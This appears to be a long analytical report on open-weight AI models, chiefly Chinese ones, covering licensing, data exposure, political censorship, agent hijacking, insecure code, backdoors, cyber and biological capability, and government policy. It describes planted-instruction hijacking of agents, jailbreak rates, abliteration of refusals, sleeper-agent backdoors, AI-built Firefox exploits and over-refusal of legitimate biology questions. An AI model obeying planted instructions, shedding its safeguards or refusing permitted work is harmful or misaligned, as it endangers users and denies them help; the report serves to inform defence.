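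The license resembles Kimi K3's. Anyone can use, change and sell Ergo, but a company that offers it to others through an API needs a separate agreement with Amazon once its total revenue reaches $20 million in twelve months. Microsoft and Google would therefore need Amazon's permission to offer it this way. Unlike Moonshot, Amazon doesn't require large customers to display the model's name. Users may not deliberately remove the model's safeguards, and Amazon says it hasn't designed or tested Ergo for uses that EU law treats as high-risk, such as choosing among job applicants.

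Customers who want to avoid Chinese models now have a reasonable substitute for coding. Lambert recalls Amazon's chief executive telling investors that customers want a good open model they can control and worry about depending on China long term. In KIberblick's view, customers who already run Kimi, GLM or DeepSeek have no compelling reason to switch.

### Mistral

Mistral Large 4 is the main recent open-weight model from outside China and the United States. No American open-weight model in Amazon's comparison except Ergo matched its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 or AutomationBench-AA. Mistral Large 4 trails GLM-5.3 in every column of the table, so a European customer who wants neither an American nor a Chinese supplier has to accept a weaker model.

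### What still holds American open-weight models back

Money explains why Arcee and the Allen Institute haven't matched Kimi. Federal policy has encouraged open models since 2025, but a small developer still has to find the $200 million that a leading model may cost. The larger American companies could easily pay this, but money alone hasn't been enough to match the Chinese models. Reflection AI raised ten times that amount, but its model, Beam, is behind GLM-5.3 on every test in the table. Nvidia, which has more money and chips than any Chinese lab, did worse still with Nemotron 3 Ultra.

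Zuckerberg blames restrictions on training data that foreign labs don't face. These restrictions may raise costs, but Amazon works under the same laws and still passed GLM-5.3. Meta also had Muse Spark to learn from, but its open models remained well behind Kimi.

The unwillingness of American companies to publish their best models matters much more. Opus 5.5 scores 61 on Terminal-Bench Science and Kimi scores 36. If Anthropic published the weights of Opus 5.5, the Chinese lead in open-weight models would end immediately. The lead depends on a commercial decision by three or four American companies, and they have few reasons to change it while customers pay for access. In August Constellation Research thought Amazon and Google were unlikely to push open models because both had invested in the closed labs. Amazon was pushing them less than four months later, but unlike Google, it had no successful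 closed model to protect.

American companies also release open models less often. Lambert's Harvard lecture includes a timeline of key open-weight models up to August 2026. After Llama 3.1 in July 2024, it lists ten Chinese models and one American model, gpt-oss. Sixteen months passed between Llama 4 and Muse Glimmer, whereas Moonshot released four versions of Kimi between January and October 2026.

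Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 13 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and K3.1 Pro, three months later, scored more than 60. Amazon's Ergo, at 46 percent, was well behind Moonshot's best model on that test in December, though it would have been far ahead if Amazon had released it in September. American companies are now releasing models faster, with Beam, Inkling 2 Small, Ergo and Nvidia's Nemotron 4 Super all appearing between October 5 and December 1. But these came from four different companies, none of which has yet shown that it can improve a leading open model every few months.

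Whether American developers keep releasing open-weight models depends partly on what they earn from them. Amazon and Nvidia can recover the cost by selling chips and computing, while Thinking Machines has no comparable business. Amazon and Meta have copied Moonshot's practice of requiring agreements from large hosting providers, and Lambert considers it crucial whether such agreements bring in enough money to last. Meta has already changed course twice since Llama 4.

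## What a company takes on when it runs a Chinese model

Where a company runs a Chinese model determines who sees its data, but it doesn't change what the lab trained into the weights. Tests have found political censorship in the weights and, in some models, weak resistance to manipulation. Two studies found that some Chinese models write less secure code when the prompt mentions certain groups or governments. Nobody appears to have publicly shown a deliberate backdoor in a released Chinese model, though current tests would probably miss a well-hidden one.

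### Where the data goes

A company that uses a lab's own app or API sends the lab everything the model processes, such as source code or customers' names and complaints. China's National Intelligence Law requires companies to assist state intelligence work, so a Chinese lab can't fully guarantee confidentiality.

An American provider that hosts a Chinese model doesn't need to send anything to the lab that made it. The provider still sees the customer's data, so the customer has to trust the provider's security and its promises about how long it keeps records. OpenRouter's customers also have to check whether their requests go to an American provider or to the lab.

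If the company runs the model on its own machines, no outsider receives the data. The weights can't contact anyone on their own, but an agent built on them can if the company gives it email or web access. Some releases also include code, which needs the same checks as any other downloaded software. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that the company takes over jobs a provider would otherwise do, including access control, logging, monitoring and adversarial testing.

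| | Lab's app or API | US hosting provider | Own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the data | The Chinese lab | The provider | No outside company |
| Who can change or withdraw the model | The lab | The provider | Only the company |
| Filters around the model | The lab's | The provider's, if any | The company's, if any |
| Behavior trained into the weights | Remains | Remains | Remains |

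### Political censorship

China's 2023 rules require generative AI services to "adhere to core socialist values" and forbid content that could undermine national unity or incite subversion, as the American security company CrowdStrike explains in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The Cyberspace Administration of China must approve every generative AI service available in the country, according to *What's in America's Code?* (2026), a study by the defense contractor Booz Allen.

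China's content rules apply to services offered to the public in China, so they don't cover someone who downloads a model in Ohio. But a lab that runs a chatbot in China needs a model that complies, and training a second, uncensored one for export would cost extra. Labs can also add filters to their own apps, but these aren't included when someone downloads the weights.

CrowdStrike showed that some of DeepSeek-R1's censorship is in the weights themselves. It ran the model without any outside filter and asked for code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government bans. R1 refused 45 percent of the time, while Western models almost always wrote the code. R1 often worked out a detailed plan in its reasoning, then gave a one-sentence refusal. Anthropic claims that DeepSeek had Claude write answers that would pass Chinese censorship, which may be one source of training examples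 for this kind of behavior.

CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, measures political slant by asking models questions and counting how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points their answers agree with. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with 5 percent in English and 12 percent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 percent for American models. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, summarized the results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, saying that DeepSeek's models produced four times as many misleading narratives as American models. For a company that works only in English, V3.1's figures imply a ratio closer to two to one.

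Kimi K2 Thinking's answers varied even more by language. CAISI found that they agreed with about 26 percent of the talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English, though it used a larger set of questions, so these scores can't be compared with V3.1's. In Spanish and Arabic the model showed very little censorship. A company with Chinese-speaking customers therefore has more reason to test for slant, and needs to test in Chinese.

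Booz Allen tested how often AI models refused to write or check software for American agencies on subjects sensitive in Beijing, such as an FBI app for Chinese whistleblowers. The four Chinese models' refusal rates ranged from 8 to 80 percent, while Claude Opus 4.6's was 2 percent.

Booz Allen also wrote prompts about Russia to test whether the models refused because the subject was China or because the work was for the military or police. It writes in its technical appendix that every Chinese model refused the China version and accepted the Russian one "in all cases", which can't be right if one of them refused only 8 percent of the time. The list has eleven prompts about China and nine about Russia. The two without a Russian counterpart, the whistleblower app and a messaging service for Uyghurs abroad, are among the most political.

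The models' written reasoning is better evidence that politics was the cause. Kimi K2.5's explanations for refusals in English included the statement that a group was "banned in China in accordance with the law". A company that uses Kimi to summarize invoices may never see such an answer, but one that uses it to help travelers in Taiwan or Tibet could.

### Instructions hidden in the data

CAISI defines agent hijacking as planting malicious instructions in data that an agent may read, so that the agent takes harmful actions its user never asked for. For example, an agent that reads email might obey an emailed instruction to forward its user's passwords.

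In September 2025 CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 against American models drawn from GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. NIST reported that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow planted instructions. In a simulated workplace, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. Ticong reports that R1 tried to pass on two-factor login codes in 37 percent of tests, compared with 4 percent for the American models.

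R1-0528 was also easy to jailbreak, meaning that a specially written prompt could get past its refusals. With a common jailbreak, it answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. A company that uses such a model in a public chatbot would need its own filters.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI placed attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents, and had the attacker attempt four tasks. It tried 31 publicly known attacks on each model, picked the most effective one for each situation, and tested it on new cases. None hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also used software that keeps revising an attack to suit a particular model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attempts than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones.

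DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 were among the models in that round, so GLM-5.2's result doesn't carry over to every Chinese model. The result does show that a Chinese lab can train a model to resist known attacks. CAISI tested the American models with their developers' safeguards outside the model, and the Chinese models without any. That comparison is fair for a company choosing between Claude's API and a model on its own servers, but it is less useful for judging which lab trained its model better.

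No model is safe from hijacking. In a public contest, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models, and each model failed at least once, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on weaker ones too, but rarely the other way around. Attackers can also practice on an exact copy of an open-weight model without anyone noticing. Companies therefore need to limit what any agent can do, especially if its model is easy to hijack, for example by requiring a person to approve payments.

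### Less secure code

CrowdStrike tested R1 on 50 programming tasks, varying the description of the customer (for example, "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan"). It ran 121 versions of each task five times, which produced 30,250 responses. Another language model judged how secure the code was, and its accuracy was 91 percent on the 85 responses that a human reviewer checked.

R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time when the prompt didn't describe the customer, and 27.2 percent of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 percent, but it is 43 percent, or about 8 more flawed programs in every hundred.

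Each of these rates comes from 250 responses, so the mention of Tibet added about 20 flawed programs. With 120 descriptions to compare, chance alone could produce one or two increases that large. But CrowdStrike found significant increases for mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, all subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive, and that pattern is unlikely to arise by chance. The effect is therefore probably real for R1, unless the political words also influenced the judge.

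In a follow-up test, R1 built a website with sign-up forms and user accounts for a Uyghur group, but the site never checked whether a visitor had logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page. The site had severe flaws in every repetition of the test, while the websites R1 built for a football fan club had milder ones.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write bad code. It suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow behavior changes its behavior elsewhere. For example, if R1 learned to treat Falun Gong as bad, it might also do worse work for the group.

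Booz Allen found a different pattern in newer models. When the customer was a US government agency, Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130 percent, MiniMax M2.5's by 20 percent and DeepSeek V4-Pro's by 5 percent. Kimi K2.5's didn't change, and Claude's fell by 18 percent. Qwen's increase is large enough to deserve a closer look, but DeepSeek's may well be noise because so few runs were scored. Refusals left only 1,016 of the 3,389 test runs with a score, or about 200 per model, spread across eight tasks and many kinds of customer.

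The CrowdStrike and Booz Allen studies support each other less than they seem to, because CrowdStrike's strongest results concerned groups that Beijing represses, while Booz Allen's main result concerns the US government. Kimi was also among the models that refused political tasks most firmly, yet its code didn't get worse for American agencies, so political training doesn't always make a model write worse code for them.

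Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Fox News that the study's stronger claims lacked support and that its prompts were unnatural, since a real government programmer would rarely tell the model who they worked for. Lennart Heim, an independent AI researcher, found the study credible but thought the difference was "probably not that large in practice". He also pointed out that an agent can learn who its user is without being told, because existing code files often begin with a license notice naming the owner.

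Booz Allen says standard security scanners missed many of the flaws. But the flaws it looked for included passwords written into the code and outdated encryption, which scanners commonly search for, and its own appendix counts findings from the scanner Semgrep. Booz Allen also sells security testing to the government and recommends that Washington ban the models. Still, R1 wrote insecure code 19 percent of the time when prompts contained no political words, which is reason enough for a company to check the code a model writes.

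### Hidden backdoors

A backdoor is harmful behavior that a model's developer, or someone who tampered with the training data, has tied to a trigger. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears. To plant a backdoor, a developer can train the model on good answers to ordinary prompts and bad answers to prompts that contain the trigger.

In 2024 researchers at Anthropic built models with hidden backdoors, which they called sleeper agents. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the backdoors. When the researchers trained a model on prompts that brought out its bad behavior, it sometimes learned to recognize its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

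Ordinary evaluations can miss a backdoor because they are unlikely to contain the trigger. If the trigger is five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences. CrowdStrike tried 121 descriptions and found a pattern because it guessed which subjects would matter.

Even a tester who knows the trigger will find a subtle effect hard to detect. The tester would need about 400 responses with the trigger and 400 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the share of flawed programs from 19 to 27 percent at the usual level of statistical significance. Booz Allen writes that most companies' acceptance tests run each prompt once.

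Neither study found a deliberate backdoor. Booz Allen saw no model put a backdoor into the code it wrote, and says it has no proof that any of the flaws were intentional. Heim called it "pretty implausible" that the labs had planted these particular triggers, though he considers it technically possible. In April 2026, the chairmen of the House Select Committee on China and the Homeland Security Committee announced their joint investigation and said that the models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities". The published evidence supports this only if "hidden" means hard to notice.

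The lack of a known backdoor in a Chinese model is weak evidence that none exists, since a good one would be hard to find. But a lab would take a considerable risk by planting one in weights that anyone can keep. It couldn't recall the copies, researchers could go on testing them for years, and a discovery would probably ruin its business abroad.

### How far inspection and retraining help

Supporters of open weights reply that users can study, retrain and isolate these models, which they can't do with Claude or GPT. Olejnik uses Chinese and American open models every day and opposes banning them. He thinks American and European companies should instead release strong open-weight models of their own.

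The freedom to test a model is the most useful of these freedoms today. A company can keep a copy that the developer can't change and test it for as long as it likes. CrowdStrike could read R1's full reasoning and rule out an outside filter as the cause of the model's refusals. CAISI runs downloaded Chinese models on its own servers and warns that a provider's API may give different results, especially in security tests.

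Reading the weights themselves is much harder. Programmers can follow a program line by line, but nobody can look through a trillion parameters and list what the model will do. Researchers can measure a model's internal activity as it runs, and Anthropic's researchers used a simple measurement of this kind to detect when their sleeper agents were about to misbehave. But they had planted those backdoors themselves and knew the triggers, so they could check that the method worked. Someone testing Kimi or Qwen doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor or what would trigger it, so a clean result wouldn't prove that the model is safe.

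Retraining works best on behavior that the company already knows about. The American search company Perplexity retrained R1 in early 2025 to answer political questions that the model had refused. Another method, abliteration, finds the pattern of internal activity that goes with refusing and removes it from the weights, but it can also remove refusals that a company would want to keep. A company can't be confident that either method has removed an unknown trigger, because there is no way to measure whether the trigger is gone.

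Isolation limits the damage from hijacking and leaks. An agent without internet access can't send a password to an attacker, whatever instructions it reads. But isolation doesn't protect against insecure code, which a company will eventually install outside the isolated environment.

### Finding 5 and the risk of a ban

The House report's fifth finding is that the risks grow as Chinese models become more capable, and that their behavior and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". CrowdStrike's results support the claim about undetected differences, although the same is true of American models, and customers of a closed model have fewer ways to check. The claim that risk grows with capability needs more qualification. A more capable agent can do more damage once someone hijacks it, but GLM-5.2 was more capable than DeepSeek's 2025 models and also good at resisting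 known attacks.

In their foreword, the chairmen of the House Committee on Homeland Security and the China committee compare the models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress had to spend $5 billion to replace. They argue that models will be harder to trace, since a company can download one, alter it, rename it and build it into other products. Cursor's Composer 2 is an example. But a model can be much easier to replace than radio equipment, and DoorDash expected little trouble replacing most of its Chinese models.

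The main legal risk is also that a company will have to replace its model. According to Smalley, the House report recommends barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Booz Allen says the Defense Department and some other agencies already ban them on government systems. Meinhardt and colleagues urge policymakers to base such decisions on how companies use the models. A rule that treated a model on an isolated American server like a lab's API in China would ignore the largest difference between them, which is that only the API sends data to China.

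Z.ai is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies it names. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (July 2026), Uren expected the administration to add more Chinese technology companies to the list. A listing doesn't by itself forbid Americans from running weights they have downloaded, but it makes dealing with the lab riskier, including for a hosting provider that needs a license agreement.

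Beijing could also cut off the supply of new models. Uren reported that it was considering export limits that would cover open weights, while *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argued that Beijing hadn't yet decided how to balance openness and control.

Some proposals would go further than a ban on running the models. Senator Tom Cotton told Fox News that the federal government shouldn't buy software from companies that use Chinese coding tools. A supplier could replace a model within days and still have years of code that the model wrote. To identify that code for a federal customer, the supplier would need records of which model wrote it, and programmers who used Composer 2 before its origin became public wouldn't have known to keep them.

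## What happens when dangerous capabilities can be downloaded

A company can limit what a Chinese model does only on its own machines, because anyone else can download the same weights and use them as they like. A developer that publishes a model permanently gives up the power to monitor or block users, repair faulty safeguards, or withdraw the model. By the fall of 2026, an open-weight model could build working attacks on a major web browser for about $1,000 each. There is less evidence on biological weapons, and the best experiment used models that are now out of date.

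### What a developer gives up

When someone uses Claude or GPT to prepare a cyberattack, the developer can see the requests, block them with a separate filter and close the account. It can also improve the filter as it learns how people get around it, and switch off a model that turns out to be too dangerous. These options depend on controlling access, which a lab gives up when it releases a model's weights. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous skills, describes this loss as permanent in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A lab can release a safer version later, but the earlier copies stay in use.

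The remaining protection is what the lab trained into the model, mainly a tendency to refuse harmful requests. People with the weights can train those refusals away, often easily. A hosting provider can still monitor and filter an open-weight model, but an attacker can avoid providers by running it privately.

Z.ai's recent models don't refuse much to begin with. The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology that could serve either medicine or weapons, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested its successor in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time but never worked on Claude with its safeguards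 on.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and its safeguarded Claude models have controls that a developer can't attach to downloaded weights. The exact refusal rate matters most for people who use GLM-5.3 through an app or a hosting provider, and matters little to a skilled attacker, who can remove the refusals.

### How good open-weight models are at hacking

Epoch AI's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag in cybersecurity comes from a version of its index built from about fifteen benchmarks. Most of them measure how well a model can write an exploit, a program that uses a software flaw to do something the software's owner doesn't want. GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on this index in October 2026.

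AISI had tested two earlier models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in two ways. One test consisted of 70 short tasks, the hardest of which usually take an expert with ten years' experience. The other used simulated computer networks. In one of these, a model has to carry out a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. CAISI, the American testing center, also compared GLM-5.2 with closed models:

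| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, simulated networks | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |

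The gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured for most of 2025. The models are further behind on long attacks than on short tasks, though AISI considers the long-attack results weaker evidence because it has few networks to test them on. Those networks also have no defenders watching for intruders, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-protected company.

These comparisons include closed models only up to February 2026. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen, and AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps. In July, the new gap was large. CAISI found that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, which gives a model a known flaw and measures how far it gets toward a working exploit. But Kimi K3 scored only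 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 a few weeks later, and in the company's own tests only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol beat it on that benchmark, according to Axios.

Open-weight models also make up for some of their weakness by being cheap. AISI calculated that, at the developers' list prices, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore run the DeepSeek model about seventy times for the price of one Opus run. The extra attempts help if success depends partly on luck, but not if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

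### The Firefox experiment

The most concrete evidence comes from Epoch's tests of GLM-5.3 on Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so a security fix can appear in its published code before users receive the update. During that interval, called the patch gap, the fix shows attackers where the flaw is. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) examines whether an attacker with little skill could use an open-weight model to exploit such a flaw.

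The researchers gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to find an attack on each version of Firefox, using only what was public when that version came out. It succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between September 17 and October 26, each time producing a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything. The computing cost about $1,000 per version, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. The researchers described the work as a security exercise, and neither the model nor any provider, including Z.ai, refused or intervened.

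Epoch spent over $100,000 on Firefox, or about $17,000 per version, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. The $1,000 figure is the cost of one more attack for someone who has already done that work, and Epoch's researchers are not typical beginners. The six successes also weren't independent, because the attacks on the most recent versions all relied on the same additional, unpublished flaw. Epoch reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on October 27. Epoch spent roughly another $100,000 on Google's Chrome without producing a working attack.

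Anthropic had done similar work with Mythos Preview, which it had not released to the public. According to Anthropic, the model turned 8 of 18 Firefox fixes into exploits, along with 8 of 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. These results are not directly comparable with GLM-5.3's 6 out of 6, because Epoch needed only one working attack per version, while Anthropic counted each fix separately.

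### Has anyone used them to cause harm?

Criminals have shown interest in open-weight models. A security consultant told Axios that users of Russian-language hacking forums had discussed how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's refusals (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). In August the security company Dream reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

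Evidence of widespread damage is harder to find. In early October, Lambert wrote that little seemed to have changed in the month since Z.ai published GLM-5.3, and that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. A wave of disclosures of critical flaws in popular software followed, which some people called Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He pointed out that to steal anything using a flaw in Firefox, an attacker must also set up a website and draw victims to it.

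Neither the quiet September nor the busy October settles the matter. Someone who runs GLM-5.3 privately leaves no record with a provider, so investigators may never learn which model an attacker used. Disclosed flaws are often found first by defenders, possibly using closed models.

### How much time a restriction buys

When a closed lab restricts a dangerous capability, defenders have roughly as long to prepare as open-weight models take to catch up. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave it only to selected defenders through a program called Project Glasswing. They used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August, about four and a half months after the announcement, and Fasano and colleagues concluded that models with comparable abilities had arrived.

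The head start may have been somewhat longer than that. If Epoch counted its lag of six to seven months from GLM-5.3's release, the lag goes back to early 2026, before Mythos Preview appeared. That would mean GLM-5.3 can do the same kind of work as Mythos Preview, but less well.

Defenders can easily waste this time. After someone finds a flaw, the software's maker has to fix it and users have to install the update. Organizations outside Glasswing also had no special access to the model. As the Firefox results show, attackers can study every published fix until users have it. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days.

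Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that governments could no longer keep dangerous capabilities from attackers. He is right about the long run, but a few months is enough time to fix a lot of software, as long as its maintainers can use the restricted model.

### Biology

A head start of a few months helps less against a biological weapon, because developing a vaccine usually takes far longer than updating a browser. Whether AI models would help someone make such a weapon is also much less certain.

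In the summer of 2025, the research organization Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models or only the internet while attempting a series of tasks that resemble work with viruses. Four people with AI (about 5 percent) completed the whole series, compared with five people without it (about 7 percent). The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

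Many people attributed this result to a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that a scientist gets only from working at the bench. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and found another cause: the models had often given them wrong advice. Models from 2026 answer the same kinds of questions more accurately, so the trial is poor evidence that today's models are harmless. Novices might still fail, though, because correct advice doesn't supply practical skill. The trial also couldn't show how much AI helps a trained biologist.

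Open-weight models have caught up with the models in that trial. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, scored higher on Epoch's general index than the best closed models of June and July 2025.

Open-weight models also have weaker refusals. The nonprofit SecureBio maintains BioTIER, a set of 542 biology questions that experts sorted by risk. In a test of 52 models, the most cautious refused almost all the dangerous questions, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half, according to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*. A model that answers every question may still answer many of them wrongly. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) warns more generally that such tests fall some way short of estimating real-world risk.

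### What the labs do before release

The safety tests that Chinese law requires deal mainly with forbidden content, so a model that is very good at hacking could still pass them. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks, from subversion and discrimination to violations of trade secrets, and sets a minimum refusal rate of 95 percent for test questions that a service shouldn't answer.

Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, national guidance issued in September 2025 by bodies under the Cyberspace Administration, warns that AI could spread knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that open release can make misuse easier. The framework is advisory and does not limit what labs may publish. In July 2026, policy analysts told the South China Morning Post that tighter rules for open-weight models might be close (Shen, 2026, *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight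 models*).

Chinese companies have made promises of their own. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu, as Z.ai was then called, joined OpenAI, Amazon and others in pledging to publish a framework by February 2025 defining which risks were intolerable. Zhipu missed the deadline. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, made a domestic pledge to test their models and maintain safety teams. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI published a detailed framework with thresholds for cyberattacks and biological risks, but the laboratory doesn't make any of the leading open-weight models.

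DeepSeek published safety results for R1 in the *Nature* version of its paper. The company rated the model's own safety as moderate, about level with GPT-4o. It rated safety higher when the model ran with an external filter, which people who download the weights don't get. DeepSeek also acknowledged that users could remove the protections by fine-tuning the model.

Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 before publishing its weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The partners had less than two weeks to find and fix flaws, and a month later Anthropic bypassed the model's safeguards with little trouble.

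Moonshot's decision to cut hacking data from K3.1 Pro's training is more promising in principle, because removing a model's refusals can't restore a skill it never had. EleutherAI and AISI tested this on small models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). Models trained without text on dangerous biology stayed ignorant of it through much more retraining than models with ordinary safeguards, although they could still use such information when someone supplied it. Hacking is harder to leave out because it overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. Ament and colleagues took Moonshot's early benchmark results as a sign that K3.1 Pro might be even better than GLM-5.3 at the kind of work in the Firefox experiment.

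The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, gave Z.ai and DeepSeek a D and Alibaba a D− in the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, while two other American companies, Meta and xAI, also received a D. The graders rely heavily on what companies publish, so a lab that tests its models but says little about the tests gets a lower grade.

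OpenAI ran a more demanding test on gpt-oss. Before publishing the weights in August 2025, it trained private versions of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, then tested those versions. They still performed worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model, which was itself below the company's threshold for high risk. They were at most slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models, including DeepSeek's and Moonshot's. This is the right kind of test for open weights because testing the original model partly measures refusals that users can remove.

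Amazon's 2025 safety framework commits the company to checking, before release, whether its most capable models can help with weapons or cyberattacks. For open-weight models like Ergo, these checks are much more informative if testers also try retrained versions, as OpenAI did. Ergo beats GLM-5.3 on every coding test Amazon reported, and skill at coding tends to carry over to hacking. Amazon's license bans users from removing safeguards, which the company could enforce against another business but hardly against a criminal.

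### The case for releasing weights anyway

Supporters of open release argue that the added danger is small because attackers have other means. Saxe, a security researcher, points out in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that a skilled, well-funded team can already break into almost any organization. AI has also been able to write convincing scam messages for years without transforming crime. This is a good argument about skilled attackers, but it applies less to the unskilled ones Epoch tried to imitate.

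The risk a release adds also depends on which models are already available. OpenAI could partly justify gpt-oss by comparing it with Chinese models, and each new Chinese model adds only a little to the one before. Every release can therefore look harmless even as the total danger grows.

Saxe expects good models to help defenders more than attackers, because there are more defenders, they have more computing power, and they can check their software before anyone attacks it. Z.ai claims that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. But most of Saxe's argument supports giving defenders wide, monitored access to closed models, which he also favors. Open weights help most when a defender's code can't leave its own servers, or when a closed model refuses to do the work.

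Such refusals are common in biology. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) found that one Anthropic model answered only about 37 percent of BioTIER's harmless questions in October 2026, though this rose to 57 percent in early November. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher asked several models about a method for preparing patients' samples for genetic analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while all four open-weight models answered. The expert who had written the question scored the best answers from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 85 percent and the older Claude Opus 5 at 75 percent. DeepSeek's answer cost five cents. This was one question with one grader, but it shows how strict safeguards can hinder people doing legitimate work.

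Safety researchers benefit as well. Even AISI, which warns about open release, uses open-weight models for some of its own research.

The remaining argument is that if only closed models are good enough for important work, a few companies and the governments that regulate them have the power to decide who may use those models. Lambert lists this among the main reasons people support open models: "How can we trust one group to govern this technology safely?" The American order of June 2026, which briefly cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models, made the concern more concrete. A week later, Lambert and Xu (2026) warned in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* that restrictions on open models could follow.

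Open weights spread that power less widely than the argument implies, because few individuals own the hardware to run a model like Kimi K3. Open weights mostly help companies, universities and governments that can afford the hardware, or anyone willing to rely on a hosting provider. That may be enough for a government that fears losing access to American models. The argument is stronger for cybersecurity than for biology, because defenders can use the same model to repair their software, while a model that helps someone make a pathogen is much less useful for protecting people from it.

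## What governments are doing

The American and Chinese governments both encourage their own companies to publish model weights. The US government keeps Chinese models off some government computers but lets private companies use them, and most tougher measures are still proposals. In October 2026, the Chinese government proposed requiring licenses to export some AI technologies, which could slow future Chinese releases.

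### American support for open models

The White House set out its policy in *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, six months after DeepSeek-R1. The plan calls for "leading open models founded on American values", on the grounds that open models could become global standards in business and research. It leaves each developer to decide whether to release its models openly. The government would help startups and academics get computing power, encourage small businesses to adopt open models, and have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test Chinese models for censorship and security flaws. The plan includes no money to train a leading model.

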